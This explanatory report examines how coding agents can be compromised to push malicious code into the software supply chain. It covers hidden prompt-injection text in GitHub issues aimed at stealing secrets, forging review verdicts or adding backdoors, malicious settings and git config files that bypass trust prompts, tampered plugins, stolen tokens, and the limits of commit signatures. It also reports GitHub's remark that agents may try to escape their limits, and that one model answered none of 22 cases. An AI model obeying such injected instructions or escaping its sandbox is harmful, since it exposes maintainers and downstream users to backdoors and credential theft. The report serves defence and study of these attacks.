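# Malicious code changes from compromised coding agents: pull requests, signed commits and the software supply chain

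## How a code change gets from a coding agent to the people who install the software

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project's code, edits its files, runs commands and can submit the result as a change to the project. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot are among the best known. Developers ask agents to do things like fix bugs and write tests, and often look at the work only after the agent has finished.

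Almost all programs depend on packages, bundles of code that other people have published for reuse, and those packages depend on other packages. The projects, tools and services behind a program make up its software supply chain. Harmful code in one popular package reaches everyone who installs it, directly or as part of another product. An attacker who controls a coding agent on a single project may therefore be able to harm people who have never heard of that project.

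In September 2026, coding agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests (formal proposals to change a project) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting service. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), put this at more than 40 percent of all pull requests on the site, up from 17 percent in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) noted that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so 40 percent is a minimum. The count covers proposals rather than lines of code, and a proposal can still fail.

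### One bug fix, from edit to installation

Suppose a small open-source library for handling dates wrongly rejects 29 February. A user reports the bug in an issue, which is a public note on the project's page. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, then gives the issue to a coding agent.

The agent reads the issue and the files that seem relevant, finds the faulty condition and corrects it. It usually runs the project's tests as well. The agent does this in its own copy of the repository, which holds the project's files and their history, so nothing changes for anyone else yet.

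Next the agent makes a commit. Most open-source projects keep their history in Git, a version-control program, and a commit is one recorded change in that history. It contains the files as they now stand, a pointer to the parent commit, a date, a message, an author who wrote the change and a committer who recorded it. The author and committer can be different. Whoever makes the commit can also attach a commit signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key signed its contents.

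The agent then pushes the commit, which copies it to the hosting service. The service accepts pushes only from accounts with write access to the repository, so someone has to give the agent that access. Programs often authenticate with a token, a secret string that lets them act with an account's permissions. Anyone else who obtains the token can usually do the same. The agent pushes to a separate line of commits, called a branch, so the push doesn't change the default branch, from which releases normally come.

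The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch's commits into the project. Others can view each changed line and discuss it on the pull request's page.

Opening the pull request normally starts one or more continuous integration (CI) workflows. Continuous integration is the practice of testing every change as it arrives, and a CI workflow is a script that the hosting service runs to test, build or publish a project. In the date library, it might run a few hundred tests, one of which now covers 29 February. This step is risky because the workflow may execute newly proposed code on a machine that holds tokens and other secrets. GitHub therefore treats its own Copilot agent like an outside contributor, and workflows on Copilot's pull requests wait until a person approves them. Administrators can now turn off this wait, as GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval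 for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub warns on the settings page that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Next, someone other than the author reads the changed lines and approves them, rejects them or asks for something different. When an agent wrote the change, the person who requested it is partly an author and partly an outsider. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that in projects that require approvals, this person's approval does not count and another reviewer must approve the change.

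Many pull requests from coding agents have received no review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined 33,596 of them, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Of these, 24.2 percent received a formal review, and 39.7 percent received either a review or a comment from an account other than the author's. Those figures predate most of the recent growth in agent pull requests. The reviewer may also be automated. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt these agents.

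If the reviewer is satisfied, a maintainer merges the pull request. GitHub defines merging as applying the changes from one branch to another, in this case the default branch. This can happen quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human ones in Java projects. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours for agent-supported pull requests and 9.7 hours for human ones, although the agents' changes were larger (93 changed lines of Java against 52). However, the median project in the sample had three stars and three people opening pull requests. In a project that small, a quick merge may only mean that a developer accepted their own agent's work, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly a library with a million users merges changes.

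The fix is now in the source code, but users of the library still have the old version. A build, often run in another CI workflow, turns the source into the package that people install. Publishing uploads the package under a new version number to a registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. The registry's accounts and tokens are separate from those that control the repository.

Installation is the last step, and the library's maintainers aren't involved in it. Other projects list the date library as a dependency, and when someone next installs or updates one of those projects, a package manager may fetch the new version automatically. For years npm also ran a package's install scripts, small programs that execute on the user's machine during installation. In July, Gooding (2026) reported in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that npm version 12 turned them off by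 default. Developers must now approve the scripts they trust, and the rest don't run, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). This closes off one way for harmful code to run, but harmful code in the library itself still runs as soon as an application uses the library to parse a date.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Developers run agents in three common ways, which differ in what the agent can reach and in the name that appears on its work.

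An agent running on a developer's own machine can use that developer's credentials. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents describes the limits on one such agent, Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal. By default, it can access only the folder where the developer started it and that folder's subfolders, and it asks before modifying files or running commands that may be dangerous. The developer can turn off these prompts, and GitHub notes that people who let the tool work through a task by itself typically do so and grant it full permissions.

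*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are submitted under the developer's own account, while Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) breaks down the same collection of 33,596 pull requests by agent. Based on that breakdown, about 71 percent were submitted under a developer's account. Some of these agents can also run in the cloud, so the figure doesn't show how many ran on developers' own machines. Researchers identify such pull requests by platform labels and data in the commits. Without those traces, they would look to a maintainer like a colleague's own work.

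A cloud agent has its own account. Copilot's cloud agent works in a temporary environment that GitHub destroys after each session, behind a firewall that is on by default. It responds only to people with write access to the repository. It can push to only one branch of one repository, never the default branch, and it cannot read the project's ordinary workflow secrets. According to GitHub, each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as the co-author, and the commit message links to a log of the session. If a change turns out to be wrong, a maintainer can find out who asked for it and what the agent did.

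In the remaining arrangement, the agent runs inside a CI workflow and uses a temporary token. GitHub creates the token at the start of each job and limits its permissions to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Pushes made with this token generally do not start further workflows. This rule prevents endless loops, but it also means that the project's tests may not run on the agent's new code. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* tells users with that problem to let the agent authenticate as the Claude GitHub App instead, a separate identity that can read and write the repository's contents, issues and pull requests.

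The standard setup stores a key for Anthropic's service as a repository secret. The key remains valid after the job ends, and deleting the secret does not cancel it. Anthropic also offers a method that stores no long-lived key. The agent starts on an issue or a comment only if the person who triggered it has write access, unless the project has made an exception. That rule does not restrict who wrote the text the agent then reads, and anyone can write an issue on a public project.

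### The threat

The attacker in this section controls a coding agent and wants to get harmful code into a release. The code might be a backdoor, which gives the attacker access or control later, or it might do damage immediately. The attack fails if the maintainers find and remove the change after merging it but before publishing the release. The attacker does not need a pull request if the agent's credentials allow pushing directly to the default branch or uploading to the registry. Stealing a secret matters here mainly because it can give the attacker this kind of direct access.

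A compromised agent is one whose actions, credentials or surrounding software an attacker controls. One cause is prompt injection, which is text placed where an AI system will read it so that the system follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In such an attack, the agent's program is genuine, its token has not been stolen, and the logs show an authorized agent at work. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes how the company secures agents inside CI workflows, names web pages and repository issues as places where an agent may encounter such text.

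An attacker who has copied the agent's token can use it from another computer without the AI model running, and an attacker who has altered the agent's software can change what the agent does regardless of what the model produces. Training the model to resist manipulation does not prevent either attack. Revoking the stolen token stops the attacker from using it, but does not protect against a malicious issue that the agent will read again.

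An agent can also do harm without an attacker. GitHub wrote that agents "are determined to accomplish their tasks by any means" and may try to break out of the limits placed on them. Such an agent is not compromised in the sense used here, but some of the same precautions apply because they don't depend on knowing why an agent misbehaved. In GitHub's design, the agent has no access to secrets, and the system holds all of the agent's writes to GitHub until the agent has exited and automated filters have checked them.

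Mistakes by coding agents are far more common than attacks, and they make attacks harder to find. For *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) collected 675 security-related pull requests by agents, from data up to August 2025, and ran a scanner over the code before and after each change. The scanner flagged at least one new weakness in 104 of them (15.4 percent). Projects merged 52.4 percent of the 675. Some of the flagged weaknesses may not be exploitable, so the real rate of dangerous flaws may well be lower. Because uncompromised agents also introduce weaknesses, finding one in an agent's change is little evidence of an attack. To tell a mistake from an attack, an investigator needs the session logs and a record of who used which credentials.

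### Four checks on the route

A change that follows the whole route can meet four checks, each of which lets a maintainer answer one question.

| Check | Where it applies | The question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's permissions | Editing, pushing, CI workflows | What can this agent read, run and change? |
| The commit signature | Commit, and merge where the project requires signatures | Did the holder of a known key sign exactly this commit? |
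| The review | Pull request | Does someone other than the author accept what this code does? |
| The release process | Build and publication | Did this package come from the source and the build that the project expects? |

Suppose that a malicious issue misleads a cloud agent into adding a backdoor alongside the date fix. The agent's permissions allow the push, because the date fix alone would need the same push. The signature is valid too. Copilot's cloud agent has signed every commit since April 2026, which, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. Both are true of the commit containing the backdoor. If the change reaches the release process, a faithful build of the merged source produces a package that matches the source, including the backdoor. Only the review and any automated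 scans the project runs alongside it examine what the code does.

An attacker with a stolen publishing token can instead upload a package directly to the registry. There is then no commit to sign and no pull request to read, so the release process is the only one of the four that can still stop the attack.

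## How attackers gain control of a coding agent, and what it can then reach

An attacker can take over a coding agent through the text it reads, the settings files of a project it opens, its add-ons or the tokens it uses to log in.

### Instructions in issues, pull requests and comments

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In 2025, researchers used a public issue to get GitHub's agent to open a pull request containing a backdoor.

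Maintainers may not see an injected instruction, because an attacker can hide it in an HTML comment in the text of an issue. GitHub stores these comments but does not display them, and most agents receive the full stored text.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments to find out how often people write hidden text for AI agents. About 95 million of these were all the public issues and pull requests opened on GitHub from June through September 2026. The rest came from a public archive of GitHub activity going back to August 2025. They found hidden text in 4.9 million items, or 3.4 percent.

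Most of that text was ordinary, such as notes to human editors. Two language models in turn narrowed it to 13,141 candidates. The researchers compared each candidate with the project's own templates, because GitHub copies a template's hidden guidance into every new issue or pull request that uses it. In 60 percent of the candidates, all the hidden text came from a template rather than from the person who opened the issue or pull request. The researchers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept the 2,281 that addressed AI agents.

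Wording alone could not show which of these were attacks. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. Nakibly and Babo therefore classed a text as an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. They excluded tests that owners ran on their own agents, and harmless probes clearly marked as tests. Reviewers manually checked the 1,019 items that the second model had labelled as attacks and confirmed only 32. They found 11 more among items that the model had put in another category.

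| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Someone steers what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| A project restricts outside agents or asks them to identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attack | 43 | 2% |

Attacks made up about one in 3.3 million items. The true number is higher, since the search excluded visible instructions and the archive covered only a small part of GitHub's comments. The researchers also searched the introductory README files of two million popular projects and 250,000 new ones. They found four more attacks in the popular projects and none in the new ones.

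In 19 of the 43 attacks, attackers tried to steal secrets such as tokens from the agent. In eight, they tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by getting it to mark an issue as already reviewed. In the other 16, they tried to make the agent do a task of their own, and 11 of those attacks came from one account trying to get agents to star its repositories. Another of the 16 was an attempt to add a backdoor to a small game bot, whose owner had a coding agent build features that players requested. One request included a hidden instruction to add code that would secretly award the requester a million points. The stakes were trivial, but a serious attack on a project run this way could use the same method.

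Many of the attackers chose their targets carefully. Nineteen attacks were on repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files. Seventeen attacks targeted triage agents, which label and sort new issues. Six sent data to services that researchers like to use to prove that an attack works, so some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks anyway, because the services can also receive real secrets.

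The researchers did not observe whether any of the 43 attacks succeeded, but they replayed them all against five models, each acting as the targeted agent with imitation tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in eight cases (19 percent), and in none after the researchers removed the HTML comments. Each model gave only one response per attack and the researchers wrote their own prompts for the agents, so 19 percent is a poor estimate of the success rate against real projects. However, Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five, and projects tend to choose such models for agents that run on every new issue.

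Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the attacks, but it returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases. A project that relies on such a model might be safe from the injected instruction but still not get its issue sorted.

At least one platform removes all HTML comments from an issue before the agent reads it. This is simple, but it also breaks legitimate uses of hidden text, which are far more common than attacks. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that the agent receives hidden text from the project's own members and bots but not from outsiders. Neither filter stops instructions written in visible text. Closing a malicious issue doesn't remove its text either, and 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact on 10 November.

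Hidden text also carries a risk when projects use it to coordinate their own agents. The rate of such use grew fivefold between June and September. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, so a program that acts on it needs to check who wrote it. The researchers did not examine whether these projects' programs do so, and they saw no attacker copy a real marker.

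### Settings files that start a program

Projects often include settings for editors and agents so that everyone working on the project gets the same setup. Some of these settings start a program when a developer opens the project folder. A dishonest person with write access to the repository, or an attacker who has taken over the account of someone with that access, could use these settings to run malicious code when other developers open the folder.

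On 5 June 2026, an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to push a commit to Durable Task, a Microsoft project for building applications on its Azure cloud service. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) attributes the commit to Miasma, a campaign of self-spreading malware that steals credentials from developers. The commit added a program that steals credentials and four files meant to make developers' tools run it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run it at the start of a session, and the editor VS Code would run it as soon as someone opened the folder. The file for Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, instead contained an instruction to the AI model, so that part of the attack was prompt injection. Downloading the project was safe, but opening it in one of these tools could run the malware. The commit's message described a change to the source code, although the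 commit made none.

Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organizations within 105 seconds. Kurmi documented a malicious commit in one repository. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, the first report of the shutdown, offered only circumstantial evidence linking it to the campaign. HaystackID later noted that nobody had publicly established whether the disabled repositories carried the malware. Many reports went beyond this evidence and treated all 73 as infected, including The Hacker News (2026), which wrote that the incident had led to the compromise of 73 projects.

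Microsoft said it had temporarily removed repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and at first warned that some might stay offline. It later said it had restored all of them after review and had notified a small number of customers who may have downloaded content from them (Expert Insights, *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026).

The shutdown itself broke workflows elsewhere, because one of the disabled repositories held the official workflow step for deploying programs to Azure Functions, a Microsoft hosting service. More than 20 developers reported on a Microsoft forum that their pipelines had broken.

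No single patch fixes this, because the tools were using features their makers built on purpose. Kurmi advises developers to inspect a project's settings files before opening it, and to require a review for every commit so that nobody can push directly to the main branch. Anyone who opened an infected copy should treat the whole machine as compromised and replace every credential on it.

Several tools also ask whether the user trusts a folder before they act on its settings. This helps only if nothing from the folder runs before the user answers. In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents, and some of these flaws let a folder trigger programs before the user answered. Each copy of a Git repository has a settings file, which can name a program for Git to run to find changed files quickly. Agents call Git in the background to check which branch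 they are on and what has changed. If an attacker had prepared the settings file, this call started the attacker's program.

The program ran without the model's involvement and without an approval prompt. It had the user's full permissions and ran outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent executes commands. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt.

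The attack works only if the victim receives the project as a folder of files, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. An ordinary clone, the usual way to download a repository, does not copy these Git settings. Miasma's settings files, by contrast, were part of the project's contents, so every clone included them. The Git flaws are therefore a greater danger to people who exchange project folders with colleagues or clients than to those who clone public code.

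The makers of goose, Claude Code and Cursor released fixes, and OpenAI disclosed three flaws of the same kind that it had fixed in Codex. When Manifold retested on 1 September, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second feature of Claude Code still ran the attacker's program. In November 2025, Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from calling Git before the user accepted the trust prompt, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026.

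In Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, Manifold advises agent makers to switch off such settings whenever their software calls Git in the background. Users who receive a repository as files should check its Git settings before they start an agent in it.

### Tampered plugins and extensions

Agents accept add-ons, such as plugins that give them new tools, and some agents are themselves add-ons to an editor. Users rarely read the code of either, and rely instead on the publisher's name and the marketplace.

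Plugin marketplaces use pinning to try to ensure that agents install only reviewed code. Someone reviews one version of a plugin, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for that snapshot of the code. In September 2026, researchers at Air Security showed that four leading agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version. The researchers named the flaw Plugin4Shell and said the attack required no action by the victim.

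According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the remedy is a single line of code that compares the downloaded plugin with the version the marketplace pinned and stops if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI added fixes to Claude Code and Codex. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The attacker needs control of a plugin's repository, so an outsider would first have to break into a developer's account or publish a plugin that passes review.

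On October 29, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. An attacker had put the copy directly in the cache from which the marketplace serves downloads. It never passed through Anthropic's repository or Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor takes its extensions, so no check at Anthropic or Open VSX could have caught it.

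At most 5,000 users received the extension, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. It collected details about the computer and tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in remotely. On most machines, the backdoor installation failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension still added the attacker's login key and left scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled it. Cursor removed the extension, took the marketplace offline and rebuilt it, and got the attacker's server shut down. It found no tampering with other extensions and said the attacker had not reached the system it uses to release Cursor itself.

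### Stolen tokens

Token theft is both a way to take over an agent and a common reason for doing so.

The attack on Cursor's marketplace began with a stolen key. Cursor had issued it to Fireworks, a company it used to train and run models, and Fireworks exposed it. The key gave access to a store of coding agent traces, which are detailed records of what agents read and did in past sessions. Cursor normally removed credentials from these records but had missed a few. The attacker used these to get into other services that Cursor used, found more credentials there and eventually used one to replace the extension, as Cursor explained in *An update on our recent security incident* on 13 November.

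Fewer than 0.01 percent of Cursor's customers had credentials in the exposed records. Session records help investigators find out what an agent did, but they can also preserve every secret the agent came across. Cursor later replaced all credentials in its internal systems, expanded its scanning for stored secrets and, where it could, restricted the networks from which its credentials work.

The Durable Task case shows how hard it can be to end an intrusion of this kind. On 19 May, someone used a stolen publishing token to upload three harmful versions of the project's package to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, bypassing the repository and its tests. The package had roughly 417,000 downloads a month, according to OpenSourceMalware. Microsoft confirmed the removal of the harmful versions less than two hours after the first one appeared, but the malicious commit followed 17 days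 after the upload.

Kurmi traced both attacks to the same contributor's account and offered three explanations. Microsoft or the contributor may have failed to replace all the stolen credentials in May. The contributor may have opened an infected project and had new credentials stolen. Or the attacker may have used another person's token and put this contributor's name on the commit. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and each would require a different fix.

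### What a takeover reaches

How much an attacker gains depends on where the agent runs and whether the attacker steers the model or runs their own program. An attacker who steers the model can use only the agent's tools and permissions. On a developer's machine, a program running outside the sandbox can do almost anything the developer can.

| Where the agent runs | Files | Signing keys | Write access | Release secrets |
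|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | The project folder under typical default limits; everything the developer can open if a program runs outside them | Any key that the developer stores there without further protection | Every repository that the developer's tokens cover | Any publishing token on the machine |
| Copilot's cloud agent | A temporary copy of the project | No developer's key, but the agent's commits still carry a valid signature | One branch of one repository, never the default branch | None of the project's ordinary workflow secrets |
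| CI workflow | The project and whatever else the job downloads | Any key that the workflow loads | Whatever the job's token allows, in one repository | Any that the workflow gives to the job |

The developer's machine is usually the most valuable target. The credentials Kurmi says to replace after opening an infected project include GitHub and npm tokens, keys for three cloud services, and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and can also use to sign commits. If a maintainer publishes packages from the same laptop, an attacker may gain the means to change the source, sign the change and release it in a single compromise.

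Even an agent that works correctly can have too much access if its token covers several projects. Nakibly and Babo cite a 2025 demonstration in which a malicious issue on a public project led an agent to leak the contents of private repositories that the attacker could not access directly.

Agents in CI workflows vary more in what they can reach. A well-configured triage agent can read issues and add labels, so an attacker who controls it can do little more than mislabel issues. Other agents can run shell commands and access the workflow's secrets. Researchers have extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents running in workflows, using only pull request titles and issue comments.

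An attacker who takes over Copilot's cloud agent has much less to steal, but can still use the agent to propose harmful code under Copilot's name.

### Limiting the damage, and the costs

A sandbox limits which files an agent can open, which commands it can run and which network addresses it can contact. If malicious text leads the model to look for a token, the sandbox may prevent the model from reading it or block the connection that would send it to the attacker. The Git flaws show that this protection can be incomplete, because the makers had put the model's commands inside the sandbox but left some of the agent's own background calls outside.

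Sandboxes also get in the way of ordinary work. An agent may need to download a package or query a company database, and someone has to approve it. Each approval prompt interrupts the developer, who may switch the prompts off. A temporary cloud machine avoids some of this because the developer's personal files and keys were never on it, but the team has to set up the project's tools there.

Tokens with narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do after taking control of an agent. Nakibly and Babo recommend that workflows state their permissions explicitly, and that projects keep secrets away from any job that an outsider's issue or comment can start. An agent that sorts issues, for example, doesn't need a token that can push code. The drawbacks are mostly administrative, since someone has to work out what each job needs and maintain a separate identity for it, and a job will fail if its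 permissions are too tight. Short token lifetimes also help because a thief has to use the token before it expires, but a program that steals tokens can use them within seconds.

A project can also separate reading from writing. An agent that can't change anything reads the outsider's text and passes a restricted result, such as one label from a fixed list, to another program that has write access but never sees the original text. An injected instruction can then produce a wrong label but not a commit. GitHub partly achieves this separation by holding back an agent's writes until filters have checked them. The separation adds delay and complicates the workflow. It also fails if the restricted result can itself authorize a sensitive action. Eight of the 43 hidden attacks tried to forge a verdict, which would get the attacker past any security gate that the verdict can open. Nakibly and Babo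 therefore advise against letting a model's verdict open a gate on its own.

For an agent that writes code, the separation can only be partial. The issue text tells the agent what to build, so the agent cannot do its job without acting on an outsider's words. A maintainer could rewrite each issue and give the agent only the rewritten task, which would stop hidden instructions but take up time the agent was supposed to save. The game bot's owner wanted the agent to build what players asked for. The backdoor was part of such a request, so an agent in a perfect sandbox, with a token for one branch of one repository, could still have written it.

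## What a commit signature proves

A commit signature can show which key signed a change and that nobody has altered the change since. It doesn't show that the code is safe, or whose instructions led a coding agent to write it.

### The parts of a commit

Git stores each commit as a short text. The table uses the fix to the date library as an example.

| Part | Content | Does the signature cover it? |
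|---|---|---|
| Tree | A hash that stands for all the project's files after the fix | Yes |
| Parent | The hash of the commit before it | Yes |
| Author | Name and email address of whoever wrote the fix, with a date | Yes |
| Committer | Name and email address of whoever recorded it, with a date | Yes |
| Message | "Accept 29 February in leap years" | Yes |
| Signature | A block of characters | No |

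A hash is a short identifier that a program computes from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. The tree hash therefore ties the signature to every file in the project, and the parent hash ties it to the history before the commit. If someone later adds a backdoor to the fix, the tree hash changes and the old signature no longer matches the commit.

According to the Git manual, to sign a commit, Git passes the commit's text to a separate program and inserts the signature the program returns. Git then computes the commit's hash from the complete text, including the signature.

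The signature covers only the text of the commit object, which doesn't record who pushed the commit, which branch it went to or whether anyone reviewed it. Someone who can move a branch could point it back to an old commit with a known flaw, and every signature would still be valid.

### Why anyone can type any name

Git copies the author and committer from settings on the developer's computer, where the developer can enter any name and email address. The author and committer are usually the same person, but they differ when, for example, a contributor to the Linux kernel emails a change to a maintainer, who commits it. A third person may push the commit, and only the push requires a login.

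GitHub links a commit to the profile of the account that has the author's email address. In *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (2025), Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues describe pushing a commit under the name of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies. GitHub displayed it just like a real Dependabot commit. GitHub does not notify people when someone else pushes a commit with their address.

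GitHub could instead show the account that pushed the commit, but it has argued that this would often credit the wrong person. Data from Holtgrave and colleagues support that argument. Of 437,211 commits that people and bots pushed to 7,546 repositories between April and July 2024, only 30.1 percent had the same account as author, committer and pusher. Code review, bots and copies of projects hosted elsewhere can all cause a mismatch, so a mismatch alone is a poor warning sign.

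A developer signs commits with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. An impostor without the private key can't produce a signature that matches the developer's public key. After attackers compromised trivy-action, a workflow step that runs a security scanner, investigators could tell the malicious commits from the originals by whether their signatures were valid, according to *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026).

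An impostor can also leave the signature out. That looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the real developer always signs.

### How a computer checks a signature

A developer can check a commit's signature on their own machine with one Git command. Git separates the signature from the rest of the commit's text and passes both to a signature program. For PGP signatures, the most common type, this program is usually GnuPG. It reads the key's identifier from the signature, looks for the matching public key on the machine, and tests whether the signature is valid for the text.

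If the signature is valid, the program reports a good signature and prints the name on the key. In the manual's example, it also warns that there is "no indication that the signature belongs to the owner". Anyone can create a key with a maintainer's name on it, so the developer needs to get the public key from a source they trust.

Finding such a source is often hard. Holtgrave and colleagues searched public key servers for the PGP keys in their data and found only about a third. Git also accepts SSH keys for signing, but they have no equivalent key servers. Many developers therefore rely on GitHub to match keys to people.

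GitHub checks a signature when someone pushes the commit. For PGP and SSH, it looks for a matching public key that a user has added to their account. For S/MIME, which is used mainly in large organizations, it checks that a certificate authority on a standard list has vouched for the key. It also checks that the committer's email address is one the account's owner has confirmed as theirs and, for PGP, that it matches an address on the key.

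A failed signature check is weak evidence of an attack, because most failures come from incomplete setup. Holtgrave and colleagues collected about 1.09 million PGP signatures that users had made with their own keys, and GitHub accepted 82 percent of them. For another 10 percent, GitHub didn't have the public key, and for 5 percent, the committer's email address belonged to no GitHub account. Only 212 signatures, or 0.02 percent, failed the cryptographic test.

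### What GitHub's labels mean

GitHub labels a commit Verified if its signature passes these checks and Unverified if the signature fails. By default, unsigned commits get no label, but users can turn on vigilant mode to also flag unsigned commits attributed to them (GitHub, *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*).

| Commit | Default label | Label if the named author uses vigilant mode |
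|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, author and committer are the same | Verified | Verified |
| Valid signature, but the author is someone else | Verified | Partially verified |
| Signature that GitHub can't verify | Unverified | Unverified |
| No signature | None | Unverified |

The second row is easy to misread because only the committer signs a commit, and Git has no way for the author to sign as well. An attacker can name a well-known developer as the author, sign as the committer with the attacker's own key, and get a Verified label. Sharma and Kancherla point out in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) that GitHub shows a different label only if the named author has turned on vigilant mode.

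GitHub advises people to use vigilant mode only if they sign everything, because it also labels their own unsigned work "Unverified". Most developers don't sign everything, so turning it on would make some of their own commits look suspect.

### Signing with a developer's own key

To sign commits, a developer creates a key pair, adds the public key to GitHub and keeps the private key. Many developers then set Git to sign every commit automatically. Holtgrave and colleagues reviewed 55 online guides, and 19 of them recommend this setting.

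If a developer has set Git to sign commits automatically, a coding agent on the same machine can make commits with the developer's signature, because Git applies the setting to any program that runs the ordinary commit command. The signature doesn't show whether the developer or the agent wrote the change, or whether an attacker was steering the agent. A key that requires the developer to confirm each signature would prevent silent signing, but would interrupt the agent at every commit.

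The developer needs to protect the GitHub account as well as the key, because someone who takes over the account can add a key of their own. Anyone who relies on the Verified label also has to trust GitHub to match keys to accounts correctly.

### Signing with GitHub's key

GitHub signs the commits that people make on its website and, according to its *A simpler API for authoring commits* (2021), those that programs create through one of its interfaces. These are platform-signed commits, which the hosting service signs with its own key on behalf of a logged-in user, app or token. When a program uses this interface, GitHub names the owner of the login or token that made the request as the author, and the program can't choose a different one.

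This solves the problem of typed names, and the user has no signing key to lose. But anyone who steals the user's token can get the same signature, so the token needs as much protection as a key would.

GitHub also has to keep its own private key safe and check what it signs. *Forging signed commits on GitHub* describes a past flaw in the service that signs commits from GitHub's online development environment. An attacker could use the flaw to create Verified commits under another author's name. Sharma and Kancherla note the more serious risk that an attacker who controlled the hosting service could alter the code a user submits before the service signs it.

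Even when developers sign with their own keys, their signatures may not reach the default branch. A maintainer who merges a pull request on GitHub's website can combine its commits into one new commit, which GitHub signs. Another option, "rebase and merge", makes modified copies of the original commits. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that GitHub can't sign these copies because it did not really create them and doesn't have the committer's private key. Maintainers who want the rebased commits to be signed have to rebase and merge on their own machines.

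### Signing with a short-lived certificate

Gitsign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore, avoids long-lived keys. When a developer makes a commit, gitsign opens a browser so they can log in through a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. It creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the key to the developer's login. Gitsign signs the commit and adds an entry to a public log, which lets others confirm later that the certificate was valid when the commit was signed.

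To check the commit with gitsign, a reader specifies the expected signer and login provider. Sigstore's *Gitsign* warns that Git's standard verification command skips this step. That command would accept a commit that a stranger signed with their own Google account, because the signature is valid and appears in the log.

Gitsign leaves no permanent key to steal, but a thief who takes over the developer's login can sign as the developer. Gitsign can also keep the temporary key in memory for its ten-minute lifetime, so that the developer doesn't have to log in for every commit. It can also take its identity from a CI workflow, so an agent that controls the workflow might be able to sign without anyone logging in.

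| Signing route | What must stay secret | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own key | The private key and the GitHub login | The key's holder, and GitHub if readers rely on its label |
| GitHub's key | The user's login or token, and GitHub's private key | GitHub |
| Gitsign | The login, and the temporary key while its certificate is valid | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and the log's operator |

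GitHub labels gitsign's signatures "Unverified" because it doesn't trust Sigstore's certificate authority and its normal check treats the short-lived certificates as expired. A project that adopts gitsign therefore has to check the signatures itself.

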